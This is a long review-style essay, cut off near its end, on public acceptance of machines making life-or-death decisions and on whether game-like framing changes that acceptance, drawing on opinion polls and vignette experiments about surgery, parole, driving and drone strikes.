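# Public willingness to let machines make life-or-death decisions, and the effect of game-like interfaces on it

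## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Computer programs now help make decisions on which lives depend. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023), a review of the experimental research, gives some examples: who gets a kidney transplant, whose safety comes first in a traffic collision, and who goes to jail. Psychologists, pollsters and engineers have studied how willing people are to let machines make such decisions. Their results often seem to disagree, partly because the studies measure different things.

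Suppose a hospital must decide whether to perform an operation that could cure or kill a patient. (*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, uses a similar case, with an injured child, throughout its experiments.) The hospital has a program that estimates the odds from past operations, and it can give the program one of three roles. The program can advise a surgeon, who makes the decision. It can decide subject to a veto, so that the operation goes ahead unless a surgeon steps in. Or it can decide alone. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to decide, with or without a veto, rather than only asking for its advice.

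Advice and a veto differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If a surgeon never opens the file, the operation doesn't happen when the program only advises, but it goes ahead when she only holds a veto. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for the veto arrangement, in which the system produces decisions by default and a person can prevent, modify or override them. The distinction can be less clear in practice, because a surgeon who signs every recommendation without reading it has the final say only formally.

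Other researchers divide the range differently. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, offered survey respondents four options, from no AI help to full automation, for 100 tasks. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task, although each task received only about five answers, so the result for any single task is unreliable. In one option, the AI performed the task and asked a person for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", which could mean either a veto or something closer to advice. An older and much-cited list, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), has ten levels from human control to full automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such scales assume more automation always reduces human control. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision,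 whereas an airbag fires before anyone could intervene. The three roles in the hospital therefore describe who has authority, regardless of how much machinery is used.

The resistance claim is that the public resists letting machines make life-or-death decisions. The game claim is that this resistance weakens when the decision looks like a game. People who make the game claim can point to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare, and to Ukraine's scheme of awarding points to drone units for their strikes. The game claim depends on the resistance claim, because a game can only weaken resistance that already exists. People may also resist machines in one role but not another. Someone who wants a surgeon to consult a program but make the final decision accepts the machine as an adviser but not as a decider. A single figure for "support for AI in medicine"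 would not show this difference.

### What people say and what they do

Stated acceptance is whether people say they would feel comfortable with a machine decision, support it or call it permissible. Reliance is what people do with a machine's output, and researchers measure it by how often people follow the output or hand over the task. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw a related distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour. They note that a person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. Trust also differs from acceptance, since a person can trust a program's arithmetic completely and still believe it should not decide who has surgery.

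A doctor alone on a night shift might tell a survey that programs should stay out of surgical decisions, then follow a program's recommendation because there is nobody else to ask. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among eight graduate students. The students respected their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish, and they doubted the AI's competence but used it because it was private and always available. Eight people talking about electrical engineering problems prove little about surgery, and the evidence that they relied on the AI came largely from their own reports. Still, their reasons for using it (access, privacy and no one judging them) don't depend on how good it is, so use could rise while approval stays low.

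The opposite is just as possible. A man may tell a pollster that he doesn't object to a program deciding on operations, but ask for a human surgeon when he needs one himself.

National surveys show a gap of the first kind. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in the summer of 2026, 27% of US adults used AI every day, while fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without supervision on parole, priority for a medical procedure or several other matters. This is weak evidence of a contradiction, because a person can consistently ask a chatbot for a recipe and oppose parole by algorithm. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, a poll from May 2026, is more relevant. It found that more than a quarter of Americans had used AI for medical information in the past week, and just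 as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it.

The attitudes people report often predict their behaviour badly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites experiments in behavioural economics in which attitudes from questionnaires failed to predict behaviour. In the earlier studies that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews, a general tendency to trust did not predict who relied on AI assistance. *Adjust for Trust* proposes a narrower link, between the trust a user reports after one decision and the chance that the same user accepts the next recommendation, which is much more specific than what pollsters usually ask about.

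### Aversion, overtrust and the machine's apparent mind

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. In the best-known finding, from Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, although it outperformed the human alternative (summarised in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, 2026). In 2019, Logg and colleagues found the reverse, known as algorithm appreciation. People making numerical estimates followed the same advice more readily when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both as responses to context, with aversion often stronger among experts in the field.

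Bigman and Gray use "aversion" more broadly, for any case in which people find a moral decision less acceptable from a machine than from a human. People can have this aversion without misjudging how well the machine performs. When performance does matter, they may also misjudge how well humans perform. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative German survey in which respondents thought human experts would err 20–30% of the time when predicting credit default or reoffending, which is probably too low. The respondents demanded an error rate below 10% from machines.

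Overtrust is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment in which volunteers followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to a back exit, away from the marked doorway they had all entered through, and in the main test all the volunteers followed its direction. Aversion and overtrust can occur in the same person, who may reject good advice from a machine and later accept bad advice, so Raees and Papangelis want studies to count both kinds of error. A simple tally of how often people agree with the machine does not separate them.

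Mind perception is how far people think an entity can reason and plan (agency) and can feel (experience), whether or not it actually can. Bigman and Gray measured both by asking participants how far a computer or a person could, for example, think things through or feel fear. They suspected that people refuse to give machines moral authority partly because machines seem to lack a full mind.

### Games and simulations

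Gamification means adding game elements, such as points, levels or leaderboards, to a task that is not a game. *From game design elements to gamefulness* (Deterding et al., 2011) gives the standard short definition, "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts". Game framing means presenting a task so that people understand it as play, with or without points. The term "game-like presentation" covers both.

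One experiment included both gamification and game framing alone. In *Shallow Gamification* (Lieberoth, 2015), 90 students discussed problems with their study environment. According to Lieberoth's own account in Gamification Research, *Dressing Activities as a Game is Enough to Shift Motivation* (2015), one group used plain worksheets. Another sat around a colourful board with glossy cards, and each player's piece advanced according to the ratings the group gave after a discussion. This was gamification because the score depended on performance. A third group had the same board and cards, but players moved one square after each turn, so the activity was framed as a game but had no working game rules. Students in both board groups found the task more interesting than the worksheet group did, with no significant difference between the two board groups.

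The result concerns enjoyment, and the task was harmless. It has also not held up everywhere. *The Effects of Framing in Gamification* (Brühlmann, 2016) found that calling a difficult puzzle a game did not raise motivation. In NeoAcademic's *Label It a "Game" to Get Gamification Benefits* (2014), the psychologist Richard Landers discussed a side finding that is more relevant to the game claim. Students talking about study conditions discussed fewer items under the playful frame, and Lieberoth guessed that the frame had made the work less serious. If so, a playful frame might also make people take a decision about a patient less seriously. But nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to hand anything to a machine.

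A serious simulation imitates a dangerous situation and asks participants to treat it as real. The Georgia Tech fire, for example, used smoke and an alarm, put no one in actual danger, and was not presented as a game. Researchers can easily confuse simulations with games because neither has real consequences for the people taking part. To show that play itself makes people readily hand decisions to a machine, researchers have to show that a serious simulation with equally imaginary victims would produce a different result. Realism also has its own effects, which are not always the expected ones. The Georgia Tech team noted that participants in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

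### What each kind of study can establish

A poll can establish how a population divides over a question, as worded, at a given time, but only if the sample resembles the population. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reached 1,397 adults by dialling random telephone numbers. Its margin of error, the uncertainty from questioning a sample instead of everybody, is 3.3 percentage points. The Rutgers survey had 5,154 respondents from an online sample that was not randomly selected, and the researchers used quotas and weights to bring it into line with the US population.

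A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 75% of respondents agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgement. Yet 29% said yes when asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. These figures add up to 104%, so at least 4% of respondents must have agreed with both. They may have had a rare exception in mind, which the word "ever" allows.

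A vignette experiment can establish that a detail in a story changes how people judge it. Each participant reads one version of a short text, chosen at random. This random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, fondness for gadgets and every other trait, measured or not. A difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the text. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, half the participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and half read that an autonomous computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average permissibility rating was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

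Whether a gap of 1.53 points is large depends on how much people within each group disagree. Cohen's d expresses the gap in units of that spread:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation, which is how far answers typically lie from their average, was about 0.96 across the two groups, giving a d of 1.60. Bigman and Gray treat 0.5 as a medium effect. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 places the average member of the higher group above about 69% of the lower group, and a d of 1.60 above about 95%. A d measures only the difference between the groups. The program's 2.80 lies just below the middle of the scale, so the large d reflects the very high rating for human drivers as well as doubts about the machine. The study also cannot show what share of the public would object, because its participants were volunteers on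 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

Behavioural experiments can establish reliance because they put people in a situation where they must act. The volunteers in the smoke walked towards the back exit, but that doesn't show what they thought of it, and some might have said afterwards that robots should never direct an evacuation. Most of the volunteers were also college students who knew they were taking part in a study, though not what kind.

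Only observation of a system in use shows what people do when the consequences are real, but its users are not assigned at random. Passengers of driverless cars have chosen to ride in them, and a soldier may have had no choice, so heavy use can reflect approval, convenience or orders. Records of use are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chatbot logs preserve what users say next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions.

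The cleanest test of the game claim would combine several of these methods. Researchers would give two randomly assigned groups the same patient, the same program and the same odds, present the case as a game to only one group, and count how many people in each let the program decide. They would have to ask whether the program should decide at all, because a player who chooses which patient it should save has expressed a view on how it should decide, and may still believe that a surgeon should decide instead.

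## What people say in opinion polls

Few pollsters ask directly whether machines should make life-or-death decisions. The closest recent question comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, the series of surveys behind the Rutgers figures above. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the researchers asked US adults about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Hardly anyone would leave these to AI alone, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement at all. By then, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

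Even this question is only partly about life-and-death decisions. Parole decisions determine whether a prisoner is released, and "priority for a medical procedure" covers knee replacements as well as liver transplants.

### Surgery, triage and sentencing

YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, asked how AI's current abilities compare with those of professionals at tasks including surgery and judging court cases. For surgery, 48% thought AI was worse, 14% better and 13% about equal, while 24% were not sure. For judging court cases, 57% thought it was worse and 10% better. Opinion on diagnosing medical conditions was more evenly divided, with 38% answering worse and 22% better. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22 abilities, so each figure rests on roughly 750 answers.

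These opinions are about how skilled AI is, not whether people would permit its use. A respondent may think AI performs surgery worse than a human surgeon and still accept it on a ship with no surgeon aboard.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey, has the most direct wording of the polls. It asked 589 people in the United States how acceptable they found 100 uses of AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). "Allowing AI to determine criminal sentences without human review" averaged 1.85, surgery by a robot "without a human doctor present" 1.90, and a robot managing childbirth 1.75. Using AI to triage emergency department patients by urgency averaged 3.75, just under the neutral point of 4. None of the items concerned end-of-life care, such as when to withdraw a ventilator.

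The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation, but each person rated only 12 items, so about 70 people rated each one. That is enough people to distinguish a rating of 1.90 from one of 3.75, but too few to rank childbirth, sentencing and surgery against one another.

### The general questions that stand in for them

Most of what pollsters know about this subject comes from broader questions. In the same survey, YouGov asked how much people trust AI to "make ethical decisions", a phrase that covers both choosing between two patients and deciding whether to flatter a colleague. Five per cent answered a great deal, 18% a fair amount, 28% not much and 36% not at all, with 13% not sure. The same respondents were more likely to trust AI to "provide accurate information", with 47% trusting it at least a fair amount, compared with 23% for ethical decisions. When YouGov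 (2026) asked about trust in AI in general, in a mid-February poll for *The Economist*, 35% trusted it at least a fair amount.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to a question closer to delegation. The University of Wisconsin survey asked 2,519 adults, from 7 to 16 October 2025, whether they agreed that generative AI systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision". About 22% agreed, 53% disagreed and a quarter took neither side. But the survey had just described generative AI as a tool that creates images, text or music, so respondents were judging something like ChatGPT. They may think differently of a program that a hospital has built for one task.

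Approval is much higher when AI does research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), medical research and discoveries was the only one of 13 areas in which more Americans expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one over the next ten years, by 57% to 16% (1,330 adults, 17 February to 20 March 2026). In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) likewise found people more open to AI for heavy data analysis, such as weather forecasting or developing new medicines, than for personal matters such as religion or matchmaking. In Pew's results, 74% wanted AI to have a role in weather forecasting, while 60% opposed any role for it in decisions about how to govern the country (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025).

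Support for AI seems to fall as the question gets nearer to an individual patient. Medical research has a lead of 41 points in the Annenberg survey. A program that finds a new drug may save more lives than one that sorts patients, but it doesn't choose between people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 19 to 23 March 2026, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care as a whole, and 45% expected more harm than good. In the Rutgers survey, support for letting AI alone decide who gets a procedure first was in single digits. The three surveys used different samples and answer options, so the order is more reliable than the size of the drops.

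The results of health polls can also depend heavily on the question asked. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 adults, carried out from 16 to 20 January, in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. "Part of their care" could mean anything from typing up a doctor's notes to choosing a drug. According to the university's own release, 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

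That last figure, about half the country, may overstate how many people already hand medical decisions to machines. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 20% of adults ever used a chatbot for medical advice, and Quinnipiac found the same share for AI tools in March. Sampling error cannot account for the 31-point gap. More likely, people count different things as using AI. Someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results and decides to stay home has arguably used AI for a health decision, but might not call it asking a chatbot for advice. Sixty per cent of adults in the Pew survey read such summaries.

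Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good to society, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle answer, and 55% chose more harm. Some of that difference may come from asking about daily life instead of society, but many of Quinnipiac's 55% would probably have chosen a middle answer if offered one.

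### Adviser or decider

In the Rutgers survey, far more people would let AI assist with a decision than make it alone. For parole decisions, 26% would accept AI assistance, and for hiring, 34% would. Roughly half of respondents, the largest group, want AI kept out altogether. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, described people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" short of the final call, which fits those who would accept assistance better than the public as a whole.

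Quinnipiac's question about medical scans produced very different results. It asked respondents whether, if it were "proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human", they would rely solely on the AI, solely on a human or on a combination of both. Eighty-one per cent chose the combination, 14% the human and 3% the AI.

Only 14% rejected the machine here, against about half in the Rutgers survey. The promise of proven accuracy probably explains some of the difference. The tasks also differ, since reading a scan means finding what is there, while parole and medical priority require somebody to decide who deserves what. A second reader of a scan also has no downside for the patient, at least as the question presents it.

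The 81% who wanted both an AI and a human may expect each to catch what the other misses. Respondents were told that the AI is more accurate than a human, but not that it is more accurate than the two together, so wanting both doesn't require any aversion to algorithms. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the 81% as a sign of distrust in AI, but the first explanation is simpler. The 14% who would rely on the human alone do fit the definition of algorithm aversion, because they chose the reader they had just been told was less accurate. They were more common in households earning under $50,000 a year (20%) than in richer ones (8% to 10%), and about equally common among the young and the old.

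The word "combination" also doesn't specify who has the final say when the radiologist and the AI disagree. It covers both a radiologist who can overrule the AI and an AI that can overrule the radiologist, so the 81% cannot be read as support for giving the AI only an advisory role.

### The respondent's own life

People seem more cautious about AI when its decisions affect them directly. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports a survey from 16 to 19 March in which 2,500 adults marked how comfortable they were with AI doing each task on a list. They were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. CBS described these latter tasks as having a more immediate and perhaps more consequential effect on the respondent.

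The list doesn't separate these two properties. A wrong diagnosis is worse than a missed comma, whether the patient is the respondent or a stranger. To isolate the personal element, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about a diagnosis for themselves and the other half about the same diagnosis for a stranger.

When asked about AI's overall effects, people show the opposite pattern and worry more for others than for themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% placed the risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 24% placed the risk to themselves there. YouGov found that 46% expected AI to affect society negatively and 28% expected it to affect their own lives negatively. Pew's figures for the next 20 years were 40% and 31%.

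The two patterns are compatible because people asked about AI in general may think of lost jobs and fake videos, which mostly affect others, but have to imagine themselves as the patient when asked about a diagnosis. A poll on "the impact of AI" is therefore likely to understate how strongly people would react to a machine deciding their own treatment.

### Other countries

Nearly all the figures so far are American. In other countries, pollsters have mainly asked how people feel about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025. In that survey, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. North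 Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found more concern than excitement overall. This need not contradict the Ipsos results, since a person can expect a net benefit and still be concerned.

Trust in the people who supervise the machine differs even more between countries. Only 31% of Americans in the AI Index trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Americans who refuse to let a program set medical priorities may distrust the agency running it as well as the program. But Indonesians' enthusiasm for AI products doesn't show whether they would let a program choose between two patients. Researchers would have to ask them that question before comparing their answers with Americans'.

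### Five judgements that predict the ratings

Eriksson and colleagues wanted to know why people find some uses of AI so much less acceptable than others. In a pilot study, they tested 12 moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted acceptability. In the main study, participants ticked which of the five applied to each use: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was.

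For each use, the researchers took the share of people who ticked each judgement, a number between 0 and 1. They then looked for the weights that best turned these five shares into the average acceptability rating. For the 40 uses of AI by organisations, which include courts and hospitals, the result was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

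Putting the published shares into this equation gives the following estimates for the four medical and legal uses described above.

| Use of AI | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Estimated rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manages childbirth | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
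| Robot surgery without a doctor present | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| Emergency department triage | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 3.51 | 3.75 |

For these uses, unnaturalness, dishonesty, risk and reduced accountability each predicted rejection, while benefit had no statistically reliable effect of its own. For personal uses, such as asking AI for dietary advice, benefit was the strongest predictor and accountability hardly mattered. People seem to expect a kind of accountability from a court or a hospital that they don't expect for their own choices.

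The equation also gives a gap of about 1.55 points between surgery and triage, of which unnaturalness contributes 0.66 and risk 0.46. If that is right, showing that a surgical robot is safe would remove only part of the objection. The comparison is flawed, though, because the surgery item rules out a doctor in the room, while the triage item leaves open whether a nurse checks the result. Some participants may have rated triage higher because they imagined a nurse checking.

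The four close matches are weak evidence for the equation, because the researchers had fitted it to these same uses. In a stricter test, they predicted the average rating of each of the 100 uses from an equation fitted to the other 99. These predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit.

That is a remarkably high number for a survey, and it may be inflated because the same participants ticked the judgements and then rated the same uses minutes later. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot surgeon may tick "risky" and "unnatural" because of that dislike. To guard against this, the researchers separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and averaged the two groups' ticks with equal weight. The five judgements then accounted for 46.6% of the variation. This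 correction can also remove real differences in how people see a use, so the true figure may lie between the two. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that changing one judgement, for instance by making a named judge answerable for an AI's sentencing decisions, would change acceptance.

Participants with more experience of AI also found its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that use and acceptance reinforce each other. The trend since 2024 doesn't fit this well. Use rose sharply in the Rutgers surveys, while openness to AI in health care fell by ten points in Ohio State's. In Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Yet the share who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do was five points lower in 2026 than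 in 2023. Americans' opinion of AI has apparently worsened even as they have come to think slightly better of its ability, which is hard to explain if acceptance depends mainly on performance.

### What respondents have in mind

When Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 1% named anything medical. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI should not be used to set medical priorities may be thinking of a chatbot that once made up a reference, rather than a statistical model that a transplant service has tested for years.

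Many respondents also know little about the technology. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would give if everyone had to pick an answer. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Knowing more might change some answers, but perhaps not all. In 2024 surveys that the AI Index reproduces, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. Only 32% of the experts, who have some stake in AI's success, expected the same for the criminal justice system, compared with 19% of the public.

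It is harder to tell whether people have settled views. The Annenberg researchers questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's first and second answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, so many people had changed their answers. The national totals changed little, with 42% expecting a negative impact the first time and 39% the second. But the answers were not random. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.66, when the same people reported how often they used AI, which is a matter of fact. Opinions on delegating decisions to machines may well be less stable, because most people have had years of news about AI's impact but no occasion to consider whether a machine should run a triage desk.

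The information missing from poll questions may matter most. Quinnipiac's question on scans was unusual in asking people to assume that the machine is more accurate. The Rutgers and Wisconsin questions gave no error rate for the AI or for the official or doctor who would otherwise decide, so respondents had to imagine both and may have imagined very different ones. For example, someone who rejects AI triage may be picturing an attentive, experienced nurse, while someone who accepts it may be remembering a six-hour wait.

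## Experiments that replace a human decider with a machine

In a vignette experiment, researchers can describe a human decider to some participants and a machine to the rest, whereas poll respondents who reject a machine have to imagine who would decide instead. Bigman and Gray published a series of these experiments in 2018, and much of the later research responds to them.

Their driving study is the simplest. Participants rated how far they agreed with three statements about the driver or program: that it was appropriate for it to make life-and-death decisions on the road, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden" from making them (scored in reverse). The average rating was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a program.

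The d of 1.60 compares two groups, but it also gives the odds for two individuals. Take one person at random from each group:

chance that the human driver gets the higher rating = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(1.13) ≈ 0.87

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and √2 appears because both people vary around their own group's average. In about 87 of 100 such pairs, the person who read about the human driver would give the higher rating, compared with 50 if the change of decider made no difference. The 87 is approximate because the scale stops at 5 and ratings of the human driver cluster near the top.

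Each participant read about only one decider, so the result does not show that 87% of people prefer a human driver. The paper reports that 23 people were removed for failing a question about who was deciding, but its statistics fit a sample of 240 out of the original 242. If those people stayed in, their confusion probably narrowed the gap.

### Parole, surgery and missile strikes

In the parole case, participants saw a picture of either a supercomputer called CompNet or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. They then read that parole depends on several things, including the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which a computer is not obviously suited to judge.

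In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military story, a drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire, and the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school.

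The table gives the average permissibility of each decider, from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
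| Drone strike, reworded | Four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Drone strike | Failure or success, combined | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

The original drone story credited the colonel with a great capacity for compassion and described the computer as "totally lacking" in it. Bigman and Gray removed those phrases because such wording came close to prompting participants to favor the colonel, but the gap between the colonel and the computer shrank only slightly.

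People might object to machines simply because they expect worse results. To test this, Bigman and Gray gave 459 people a scenario in which a drone strike either failed, as before, or killed the terrorist and left a few civilians with minor injuries. Success raised the ratings of both the human and the machine, but it did not reliably change the machine's disadvantage. In the surgery scenario, HealthComp averaged 2.71 when the operation succeeded, about the same as the doctor whose patient had died (2.81). Those two figures come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, so the comparison is rough.

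However, a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decider, because a patient will usually survive an operation with a 5% risk of death whoever orders it. A participant could accept that HealthComp was right about Jason and still expect it to do worse than a doctor with future patients. The results show that people are not just reacting to a bad outcome, but don't rule out that people doubt the machine's competence.

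### A missing mind as the explanation

Bigman and Gray tested whether differences in how much mind people perceived in each decider could explain these gaps. In the parole study, participants rated the committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and CompNet 2.73. For experience, the capacity to feel, they rated the committee 3.70 and CompNet 1.20.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap in permissibility runs through ratings like these. It first measures how far the two deciders differ on each rating. It then measures how much permissibility rises with each extra point of that rating when the decider stays the same. The product of the two is the part of the gap that runs through the rating. The published coefficients for parole work out as follows:

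gap of 1.60 = 1.14 × 0.68 (agency) + 2.50 × 0.07 (experience) + 0.64 (left over)

Mind perception accounts for about 60% of the gap, nearly all of it through agency, even though the human and machine deciders differed more in perceived experience than in perceived agency. In the first drone study, however, experience accounted for most of the gap, and when the surgery succeeded, only agency had a reliable effect. These shifts may have a statistical cause. Almost everyone rated the machines near the minimum for experience, so that rating mostly reflects which story a person had read.

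Mediation does not prove that perceived mind affected the permissibility ratings, because the experiments randomly assigned which decider people read about, but not how much mind they saw in it. Dislike of the machine may have influenced the other ratings, as it may have in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues. In the surgery and drone studies, participants also gave their permissibility ratings first. People saw more mind in deciders whose strike succeeded (2.89) than in those whose strike failed (2.56), although the descriptions of the deciders were identical, which suggests that other judgements can influence how much mind people see.

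A better test is to vary the mind a decider is described as having and see whether permissibility ratings change. Bigman and Gray did this with a human decider, Colonel Jones, describing him to 485 people as having high or low agency and high or low experience. High agency raised the permissibility of letting him decide from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24.

In another study, 240 people heard a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce. Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine also seemed eerie, which cancelled out the benefit. Participants may also not have believed that it had emotions,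 since 1.95 is still far below the ratings of about 4 that Dr Jones received.

In a survey experiment reported in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 students in Switzerland to judge the use of AI to decide criminal court cases. Both empathy and the consistent application of rules affected how permissible the students found it, and the effect of empathy was stronger among those who cared more about contact and solidarity with other people. Bigman and Gray's ratings of mind don't cover consistency, though a machine may well be more consistent than a judge.

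### The machine's record next to the doctor's

Bigman and Gray also gave 100 people the surgery story and asked who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Respondents to *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (2026), a survey about doctors who direct rescue crews remotely, also wrote that they wanted a human to make the final decision with advice from a machine.

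None of those 100 people knew how good either decider was. In another study, 201 people who saw a success rate for each chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. When both had a rate of 75%, 7% chose the machine. When HealthComp had 95% and Dr Jones 75%, 72% chose the machine.

Bigman and Gray then showed each participant only one decider. Participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that their own decider succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. Among the 409 people in the analysis, the success rate had no significant effect on permissibility ratings. Across both rates, HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr Jones 2.94. Even with a 95% success rate, HealthComp scored 2.63, below the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

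A large majority favored the decider with a 20-percentage-point advantage when they saw both deciders, but the advantage made no reliable difference when they saw only one. Missing information cannot fully explain this, because everyone in the second version was given the doctors' average for comparison. People may not give a 95% rate much weight unless they see it next to an actual alternative with a 75% rate.

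Participants also had to make a choice in the first version but give a rating in the second. Because somebody has to decide for Jason, a person could choose HealthComp as the better of two options and still rate it 2 out of 5. The choice also left out the doctor with a machine adviser, which had been the most popular option. In the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans, where the AI was more accurate and people could choose a combination of AI and human, only 3% wanted the AI alone.

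These studies involved no game or points, and the story was about a child who might die. The format of the question was enough to determine whether the machine's better record affected people's answers. Many games also put options side by side with numbers attached, so a preference for the machine in such a game could come from the format rather than from play. In a 2020 reply to the Moral Machine, the same two psychologists raised a related concern about its answer format.

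### Emergency patients and donor livers

In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, a study of triage, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) first asked 50 UK residents to describe in their own words what a human member of staff and an autonomous program would each do well. From these answers and a survey of 800 people, they identified four main qualities. People credited staff with more agency and emotional experience, and programs with more freedom from bias and freedom from error.

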